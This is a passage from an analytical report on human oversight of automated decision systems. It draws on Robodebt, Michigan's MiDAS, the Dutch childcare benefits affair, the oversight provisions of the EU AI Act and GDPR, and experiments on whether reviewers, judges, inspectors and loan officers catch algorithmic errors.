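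The inquiry's recommendations, aimed partly at the rule itself, called for a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. This is close to Green's institutional approach. Robodebt also exposes a weakness in that approach, because elected ministers approved the scheme after reading a misleading description of it. Public approval works as a safeguard only if someone other than the scheme's sponsor checks the description.

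### Michigan: automated findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used software to make findings of fraud. The system, called MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and flagged discrepancies. Some of these arose because it spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a short questionnaire, which included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within 10 days, or gave certain answers, the system could find her guilty of fraud. Many people never saw the questions because the system posted them to online accounts they had stopped using.

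These decisions came from fixed rules, although the state also bought analytic software to look for fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

For the fully automated decisions, no employee considered whether the claimant had meant to deceive anybody. In others, staff took some part. The agency later reviewed both kinds, which makes Michigan unusually informative about what human involvement added:

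| How the agency decided | Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

When an employee took part, the error rate was about half as high, but about 9,900 people still received a false finding of fraud. This doesn't prove that staff halved the errors, since they may have handled different kinds of cases from those decided automatically. Both error rates are intolerable for an accusation of fraud, and the lower one would have been easier to defend in public because a person had been involved.

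Claimants, legal aid lawyers and a trade union objected, and some of them sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

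### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a predictive model and a harsh rule

In the Dutch case, the tax administration used a predictive model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they contained errors. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check.

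There was a human in the loop, but the official got no explanation of why an application had a high score. She knew only that the computer had flagged the family as suspicious, and had to look for the reason herself. An official in that position may keep asking for documents until something is missing, which would seem to confirm the score.

A separate, fixed rule could make a missing document ruinous. The administration read the law as all or nothing, so a family that could not prove it had paid its full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution might have to repay the whole €10,000. An official who understood that the family had made a small mistake could still feel bound to demand all of it, and for years the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading.

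Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give the model too much of the responsibility when they say that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and led to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. They add that many decisions rested on incorrect data and that parents could not contest them. The model selected applications for checking, but officials and the all-or-nothing rule created the debts. Many victims also came under suspicion through investigations of whole childminding agencies, in which officials stopped payments to every family the agency served. A better model would have spared some families but would not have helped others.

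A legal adviser at the tax administration warned in a 2017 memo that the agency had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament kept up the pressure. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

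The Dutch and Australian cases only partly fit Elish's account. Inquiries blamed ministers and senior officials more than junior staff. But those findings took years, and in the meantime claimants bore the consequences and had to prove that the government's figures were wrong.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act specifies what human oversight should involve in more detail than most laws do. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications and scoring people's credit.

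*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, is mainly about design. Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
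- stop it safely.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from most remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Governments can drop this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

*Article 26* of the same text covers "deployers", the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers when they will be subject to it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

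These articles address several of Green's complaints. A bank that had an untrained clerk approve 500 refusals a day would have trouble arguing that it had complied. But the articles specify what overseers must be able to do, without requiring the bank to show that they catch errors. A company could train its staff, give them an override button, warn them about automation bias and never find out whether any of this helped. Much will depend on standards and official advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

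Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but under the first two the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation has a reason to add a person to the process. Green quotes official guidance that tries to prevent this by requiring more than token review. In 2023 the EU's highest court also ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act's duties, by contrast, apply to high-risk systems even when a person really makes the decision.

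The GDPR may nevertheless be the more useful law against another Robodebt. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple averaging formula could fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions however the software reaches them. Two of the three failures above came from fixed rules, so a government that worried only about machine learning would have missed them.

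Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in use before their start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

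The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline confirms the new dates and attributes part of the delay to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Critics of weak oversight could make the same complaint for the opposite reason, because the delay leaves existing arrangements in place untested.

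### When oversight can work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures show little about competent review, because the organisations never properly set it up. Robodebt had removed its reviewers, Michigan often didn't use any, and Dutch officials had to investigate scores that nobody explained to them. Staff can also review well in better conditions. Child-welfare screeners in one American county caught many faulty scores, and the loan evaluators described earlier overrode an algorithm more selectively when they could see its reasons.

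Effective oversight usually requires time, authority and information together. Australia's social services department knew of the legal flaw in another department's scheme but couldn't stop it. The Dutch officials could examine a family's file but didn't know why it had been flagged as suspicious. A reviewer with full authority and excellent information will still miss errors if she has three minutes per case.

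Reviewers' authority also has to extend beyond single cases. If a caseworker cancels a false debt but can't report the pattern to someone with the power to suspend the system, the next caseworker will have to find the same error again. American bank regulators recognise this when they ask for "effective challenge" by people with enough standing to get a model changed.

This reply is persuasive, but accepting it means accepting much of Green's argument. If oversight works only under certain conditions, an organisation can't cite the presence of a reviewer as evidence that its tool is safe. It has to provide those conditions and check that they produce better decisions. If it can't do both, it should judge the tool as though nobody were reviewing it, and for some decisions that would mean not using the tool.

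## Whether people can tell when the model is wrong

Overrides help only when the model is wrong. People who want to limit overrides doubt that staff can spot the model's mistakes, people who want to protect discretion think they often can, and critics of oversight want proof. Researchers have tested this with online volunteers, radiologists, judges, hotline workers and admissions officers. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in what the reviewers knew that the model didn't.

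### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Early research was mostly about how far people trust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

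The experiments didn't show that people dislike algorithms, although other writers often cite them as proof of this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than they chose themselves or another person. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, while those told that it came from people moved 30%. A first guess of 143 pounds would therefore have risen to 152 in the algorithm group and 149 in the other.

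The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further. "Appreciation" here means only that people discounted the algorithm's advice less than other people's. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than the public did, which made them less accurate.

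The type of task matters too. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe that most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting, where even the best forecaster is often wrong, while most evidence of automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a more careful check could reveal the right answer.

Even with a perfect measure of trust, a manager couldn't tell whether overrides help. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and two reviewers each override 10 recommendations. If the first overrides the 10 mistakes and the second overrides 10 correct recommendations, the first ends with 100 correct decisions and the second with 80. Both have an adherence of 90%, because adherence counts good and bad overrides together, while the benefit depends on the number of good overrides minus the number of bad ones.

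High rates of agreement with a tool are hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people using RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Its positive predictive value is only 18%, so about four in five of the people it flags do not reoffend. The high agreement may well be automation bias, but a careful official would also agree nearly all the time if the tool rates most prisoners as low risk and most of them do not reoffend. A more useful measure is how often officials change ratings that turn out to be wrong, compared with ratings that turn out to be right.

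### Giving the model the same weight every day

Suppose a shop's model forecasts 100 sales every day because it has no data on local festivals. The manager knows the festival dates, but he is optimistic and always guesses 10 too high. He uses the average of the model's forecast and his own.

| | Ordinary day | Festival day |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's forecast | 110 | 150 |
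| Average of the two | 105 | 125 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |

On ordinary days the manager makes a perfect forecast worse. On festival days he has important and correct information, but he adjusts the forecast too cautiously and it is still 15 sales too low. If one day in ten is a festival, his forecasts miss by an average of 6 sales a day, compared with 4 if he had left the model's forecasts alone.

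No other fixed weight solves the problem. Weighting his own forecast at 80% would get festival days exactly right but put ordinary days 8 too high. He needs to follow the model completely on ordinary days and depart from it sharply on the few festival days.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naive advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants used an algorithm's predictions to help forecast demand for 20 products. They tended to give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had useful private information, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. This problem is different from distrust. The manager in the example trusts the model too much on festival days and too little on all other days, so raising or lowering his overall trust would reduce one mistake but worsen the other.

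In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25%. Similarly, if the shop manager knows that the model considers past sales, prices and the day of the week, he can see that his hunch about an ordinary Tuesday adds little and that the model doesn't account for the festival.

In a third experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information cut error by 34%. In the example, the manager would ask himself how many extra sales a festival brings. His own forecasts are 40 higher for festival days than for ordinary days, and adding 40 to the model's 100 gives the right answer because his habitual optimism cancels out. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical argument for asking people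 for this adjustment instead of a full forecast. A full forecast includes the random errors people make when they process information the algorithm has already used. The advantage of asking for the adjustment shrinks if people are also erratic in judging their private information, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

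Professionals also seem to have trouble telling when a model is wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists performed better when given contextual information about the case but not, on average, when given an AI's predictions. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

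A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. Suppose one in ten patients of a certain kind has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. Then the AI raises an alarm of the same strength. If it has reacted to the same shadow, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. If it has found a separate sign that she missed, the odds should rise ninefold again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist who doesn't distinguish these situations and half-trusts every alarm might triple the odds each time and arrive at 75%, which is too high in the first situation and too low in the second.

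### Reviewers who have only the model's data

The most detailed laboratory test of whether people notice a model's errors is by Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 online workers to predict whether released defendants would be rearrested or miss court, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each worker judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The score for each prediction was

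1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Giving a 20% risk to someone who repaid earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, for example. Workers with higher scores got more money.

| What people saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case, then the model's prediction after a first guess | 0.782 | 0.813 |
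| The model's prediction, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| No person involved (the model alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

So the model's advice did help people, but they would have done better still by copying it.

Telling people the outcome of each case made them predict worse than people who saw only the model's prediction. After seeing the first outcome, many predicted 0% or 100% from then on, as though they should have known it. If the true risk is 30%, predicting 0% scores 0.70 on average, while predicting 30% scores 0.79.

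In Green and Chen's study, making a first guess before seeing the model's prediction worked best, partly because people's unaided guesses improved as they saw more of the model's predictions. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Singh, 2025) separates learning *from* an AI, which improves a person's own judgement, and learning *about* an AI, which is finding out how much weight its advice deserves. Green and Chen's workers learned from the model but showed little sign of learning about it, since they could not reliably rate its accuracy or their own.

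Participants also did not usually rely more on the model when its predictions were better. The abstract of *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports this for all conditions, but the paper acknowledges one exception. People judging borrowers relied more on the better predictions if they also saw an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered the risk. Among people judging defendants, the same kind of explanation was associated with more reliance on the worse predictions. I would not draw strong conclusions from either result.

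People varied how much they relied on the model, but partly by the defendant's race. When the model predicted a higher risk than people would have given on their own, those shown only the prediction moved about 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% for White defendants. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction reduced this gap from 38 percentage points to 7.

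This experiment is probably not a fair test of oversight. The workers saw the same facts that the model had used, plus the defendant's race and sex, so they had almost no extra information to help them spot its mistakes. The researchers also judged each prediction by a single outcome, so some of the "errors" that people missed were due to chance. If ten borrowers each have a true default risk of 30% and three of them default, a prediction of 30% will look good for the seven who repay and bad for the three who don't, even though nobody could have known in advance which three would default.

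*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and letting them monitor and adjust its recommendation raised that figure by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and the chance to adjust made the final decisions less accurate overall. People's willingness to use a system would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether human oversight was working.

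### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. When the predicted risk of removal was highest, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

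The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values for information such as a family's previous contact with child welfare. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared workers' decisions with both the original and corrected scores. The full study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

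Workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the scores they were shown. Among reports that showed a middle score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, because after visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other reports they investigated.

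Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They were only modestly more likely to override the tool when it wrongly called for an investigation, doing so 43% of the time, compared with 34% for all reports where it called for one. Needing a supervisor's approval probably discouraged some overrides. A worker who declined to investigate a family with a correctly high score had not necessarily made a mistake, because the score was only one of the things she was supposed to consider.

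Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have triggered the supervisor rule. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they weren't simply ignoring the tool. The later rate was about the same whether the screen showed a high score or a mistakenly low one, so the scores can't easily explain the rise. The new system may have made workers read the records more carefully, but the study can't test that.

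Unlike Green and Chen's volunteers, these workers had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's database and see the history that the tool had misread as zero. They had also learned to read those records before the scores were introduced. This kind of error is unusually easy for a person to catch because the correct information is available to check. The findings are much weaker evidence that people can catch errors in how the model derives its score, or errors in the records themselves.

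Workers can also catch bad cases without noticing the fault that causes them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they also see a risk that workers would have trusted a neat summary of the data and stopped opening the database.

### When the score hardly changes the decision

Some professionals carry on much as before when given a model, neither deferring to it nor correcting it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in a court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made mistakes about reoffending at about the same rates as judges who didn't receive them. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing faded over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely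 on such tools too heavily, though few good studies exist and nearly all are American. An average effect of zero can also hide differences in individual judges' skill.

College admissions officers appear to be similarly hard to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they scored 14,305 of 19,545 applicants differently, by an average of about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

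Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues say they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The experiment doesn't show that oversight succeeded, because it can't distinguish between officers spotting that some scores were unreliable and officers paying little attention to any of them. Admissions also has no agreed right answer against which to check the officers or the models. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown the officers doing what oversight policies expect. The university had also made the score easy to disregard by using it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with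 no automatic consequences.

Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 field study of student advising at Georgia State University, in which Schechtman and others estimated that advisers had plausibly relied on information from outside the algorithm in choosing about two-thirds of their interventions. As with the admissions officers, the evidence shows that people used their own judgement, but not how often they were right.

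### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

People usually propose helping reviewers by explaining the model's output. Green and Chen found that people's predictions were no more accurate with explanations than with the plain number. But the loan evaluators described earlier did benefit from seeing an algorithm's reasons.

These results are easier to reconcile if explanations are more useful to reviewers who have information the model did not use. "This applicant's risk is high because of her low income" gives little help to a reviewer who has the same income figure and doesn't know how much it should count, but it is useful to a loan officer who has just learned that the applicant starts a better job on Monday. A list of the model's inputs may be enough for that purpose, as it was in the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, and is less likely to make a wrong answer sound convincing. De-Arteaga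 and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct.

Showing reviewers how uncertain each prediction is might help them decide where to spend their time. The admissions experiment did not test this, despite its title. Officers saw only one of the two models' scores for each applicant, so they could not tell when the models disagreed, such as when one gave an applicant a 5 and the other an 8. Seeing both scores would have warned them that the applicant's score depended on an arbitrary choice of training data, but would not have told them which score was better.

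A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence reliably changed how well the combination performed. The experiments varied widely, so explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others even though their average effect is near zero.

### Whether better models leave less to catch

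The same meta-analysis found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more favourable for creating content. If this pattern holds, human review will make the results worse for more decisions as models improve.

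If all errors are equally harmful, the rule in the previous section implies that reviewing a model that is wrong 1% of the time does more good than harm only if reviewers are more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The hotline workers, who did better than most reviewers in this research, investigated families whose risk the model had underestimated only about twice as often as other families with similar scores.

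As a model improves, its remaining errors may also become harder to catch. Engineers will tend to fix the most visible faults, such as the false zeros in Allegheny County, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that nobody could have predicted. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, adds that people may try less hard as the model improves.

But a model can improve a lot without learning what the reviewer knows. If the shop trained its model on ten more years of sales but nobody gave it the festival dates, it would still forecast 100 on a festival day, and the manager's knowledge would be as useful as ever. Once somebody adds the dates, the model will correctly forecast 100 on ordinary days and 140 on festival days. If the manager then keeps averaging in his own forecasts of 110 and 150, the same habit that used to cut the error on festival days from 40 to 15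 will make the forecast 5 too high every day.

Language models make this more pressing, because they can take in some of what only staff used to know. None of the individual experiments described above gave reviewers a language model, so we mostly have to infer from simpler systems how well people catch a language model's errors. Lee and colleagues caution that their reassuring result may not hold for reviewers who lack expertise or freedom. They cite a 2025 study by Wilson and others in which biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions.

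Whether people catch a model's errors may depend more on their experience than on the type of model. The hotline workers had judged reports for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after 2016 would catch as many errors. Many reviewers today have only ever done their job with a model's answer in front of them.

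## How pay, blame and effort shape the use of recommendations

A reviewer who spots a model's mistake may still follow the model because nobody will blame her for doing so. Another may ignore a model he knows is usually right, because a better decision would bring him only extra work. To an observer, both look like poor judgement. Training might help people who misjudge a tool, but it won't do much for people who understand the tool and have their own reasons to use it badly.

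### Boston's restaurant inspectors

The Boston pilot described earlier shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In four rounds between 1 February and 25 March 2016, the head inspector asked each of the city's 20 to 30 inspectors to rank the restaurants in their area in the order they would inspect them. The city then mixed each inspector's top choices with a similar number from each of two algorithms, shuffled the names and gave the inspector the combined list. It told inspectors that some of the additions were based on data, but didn't mention algorithms.

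Restaurant inspections score 1 point for a minor fault such as standing water, 2 for a critical one such as fruit flies, and 5 for one likely to make diners ill, such as poor refrigeration. Glaeser and colleagues found that the inspectors' own picks averaged 8.19 points, while those of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, averaged 4.51 points more. A simpler algorithm, which chose the restaurants with the worst average record, beat the inspectors by 4.02 points, and the difference between the two algorithms could easily be chance. Yet inspectors visited 61% of their own top 20 and only 31% to 32% of each algorithm's top 20.

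On these figures, an inspector who makes ten visits, three of them to restaurants picked by the simple average, would find about 94 points. Replacing the average with the random forest would raise the total to about 95. Persuading her to use the simple average for six visits instead of three would raise it to 106.

#### The restaurants nobody visited

This arithmetic assumes that the unvisited restaurants were as dirty as the visited ones, which nobody can check. If inspectors visited only the listed restaurants they expected to be dirty, the results would make the algorithms look better than they were. The restaurants that inspectors visited from the random forest's list averaged 12.7 points. If the 69% they skipped averaged about 6.2, the whole list would have been no dirtier than the inspectors' own picks.

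The researchers looked for this kind of selection by comparing the ranks of the restaurants inspectors visited. Inspectors had not mainly visited the restaurants at the top of the random forest's list, and those they visited from the simple average's list ranked only slightly higher than those they visited from their own. This is weak evidence against selection, because rank within the top 20 did not predict violations, and inspectors could have picked restaurants they knew to be dirty from any position on a list.

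Many restaurants appeared on more than one list, so in a 2022 draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues separated out the restaurants that only one method had picked. Those picked by inspectors alone averaged 6.8 points, and those picked by either algorithm alone averaged about 5 more. Inspectors visited 58% of the first group and 27% to 29% of the others. The researchers acknowledged that the skipped restaurants might be much cleaner, in which case a city would gain less from having inspectors follow the lists more closely.

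#### What the inspectors were trying to do

In 2019 the researchers left open whether inspectors were pursuing other goals, such as fairness. By 2022 they had tested four possibilities and found little support for any:

- Inspectors said the lists ignored distance, but they often had an algorithm's pick closer by than the restaurant they visited next.
- The restaurants they preferred had gone slightly longer since their last inspection (181 days, against 153 and 165 for the algorithms' picks), but this could be chance.
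- They did not concentrate on the most serious violations.
- They did not favour busier restaurants, where a problem would affect more people.

The published article, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), is slightly less critical of the inspectors. It concludes that they overrode the lists partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes.

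The four goals tested in 2022 did not include fairness, although the 2019 draft gave a reason to examine it. About 54% of the algorithms' top picks served what the researchers called ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors'. An inspector might have departed from the list because they thought this unfair, and none of the four tests could have detected that motive.

The researchers' best guess is that inspectors trusted old rules of thumb, such as that chains, seafood restaurants and long-established businesses have more violations, which would be poor judgement. They think favours to owners are unlikely, because inspectors change area every two years. The inspectors' workload also gave them mixed incentives. They had a reason to find dirty kitchens early, because a complaint about a restaurant they had skipped would force them to visit at short notice. But finding a critical violation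 committed the city to a second inspection within 30 days, so a clean restaurant meant less work. The pilot changed neither pay nor the consequences of ignoring the list, so it can't show which mattered more.

Other cities seem to have the same problem. For the 2022 draft, the researchers interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors the final say. In one department that provided algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used them. A manager elsewhere defended inspectors' discretion by pointing out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more visits before the season starts. This is information that inspectors have and a model might lack, but the department could also add the baseball schedule to the model.

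### Cover for a lenient decision

Kentucky provides a cleaner test of incentives, because judges there already had the predictions before they began to receive recommendations based on them. Court staff scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

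Recommendations can affect decisions even when they give judges no new information. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before a law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the law raised such releases in these groups by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. They did not rise in the same way among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

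Part of that rise may have come from another change in the law, which made it compulsory to discuss the risk level. Albright separated the two effects as follows:

1. She compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate risk (13 points) and high risk (14). After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.
2. Before the law they had already been 6.5 points more likely to avoid it, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
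3. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line was worth 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases all along.
4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

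Earlier versions gave larger figures for these borderline cases, 50% in Albright's March 2024 paper and 40% in Albright's November 2024 abstract. The effect has shrunk with more careful analysis but is still large. It also appeared among people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors, where the judge can hardly have learned anything from the label "low risk".

Albright attributes this to the blame judges face. The public can see when a judge wrongly releases someone, but not when a judge wrongly jails someone. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that once the law was in place, some of the blame for a bad release could go to the legislature.

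Her data fit this explanation but include no measure of blame. Judges may also have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. All three motives would make a recommendation powerful even if it gave judges no new information, so managers should treat the wording of advice as a policy decision. Kentucky's legislature used it that way. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. A cutoff that matched the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

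In the March 2024 version, Albright reported that Black defendants gained less from the advice than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. She suggested that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in more racially mixed places. The main text of the 2025 version omits this analysis.

### When going against the tool is costly

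Blame can also make people follow advice they know to be wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who shares the organisation's goals but suffers an extra penalty if she goes against the tool and is wrong. The penalty might be an audit, a reprimand or regret.

In the lending example from the start of the report, the bank should lend when the risk of default is below G / (G + L), where G is what a repaid loan earns and L is what a bad one loses. Now let Δ be the extra personal cost to a loan officer if she lends against the tool's advice and the borrower defaults. When the tool recommends refusal, she will lend only if

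p < G / (G + L + Δ).

With G = 100 and L = 900, the bank's cutoff is 10%. If Δ is 1,000, her cutoff falls to 5%. Suppose the tool estimates an applicant's risk at 12% and recommends refusal, but she has learned something that lowers it to 7%. She will refuse the loan even though the bank would gain 30 on average from it. The model also allows for a penalty for wrongly choosing the safe option when the tool recommended going ahead. That penalty has little effect in lending, because mistaken refusals stay hidden.

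McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties raise adherence and make decisions worse. In some cases, advice leads to worse decisions than no advice. For example, a tool might give ten loan applicants a 12% risk of default when the loan officer can tell that five are really at 7% and five at 17%. If the tool recommends refusing all ten, she refuses them. If it makes no recommendation, she lends to the safer five and the bank gains 150. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that designers make the tool less often recommend the action people find hard to resist, and have it answer "don't know" when its predictions are least certain.

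Their proof assumes that the person combines her own knowledge with the tool's advice correctly. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did not do this, and a penalty that discouraged them from overriding the tool would probably have improved their decisions. Whether an organisation should penalise overrides therefore depends on how good the overrides are.

Protection from blame can improve decisions when an officer is too cautious. An officer who fears blame may feel a bad loan as a loss of 1,900, which gives her a cutoff of 5%. If a recommendation to lend reduces that loss by 1,000, her cutoff returns to the bank's 10%. But an officer who already felt only the bank's own loss of 900 would now feel no loss, and would approve any loan the tool recommended, however risky she knew it to be. In Kentucky, the legislature evidently thought judges were too cautious. Albright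 measured how often judges followed its advice, which doesn't establish whether the legislature was right.

### Keeping employees and shop owners happy

Concern for relationships also affects whether people use recommendations. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm. About 60% used the algorithm when it gave a high rating, but about 42% did when it gave a low one. The reluctant managers tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and did not seem to think the algorithm was technically flawed.

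Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating, but letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use to 63%, which closed the gap. The researchers think this worked because managers felt they understood the calculation. However, the employee was imaginary, so the ratings could not be compared with actual performance. A real manager who dreads an awkward conversation might choose weights that produce a kinder score, and the records would still show that she used the algorithm.

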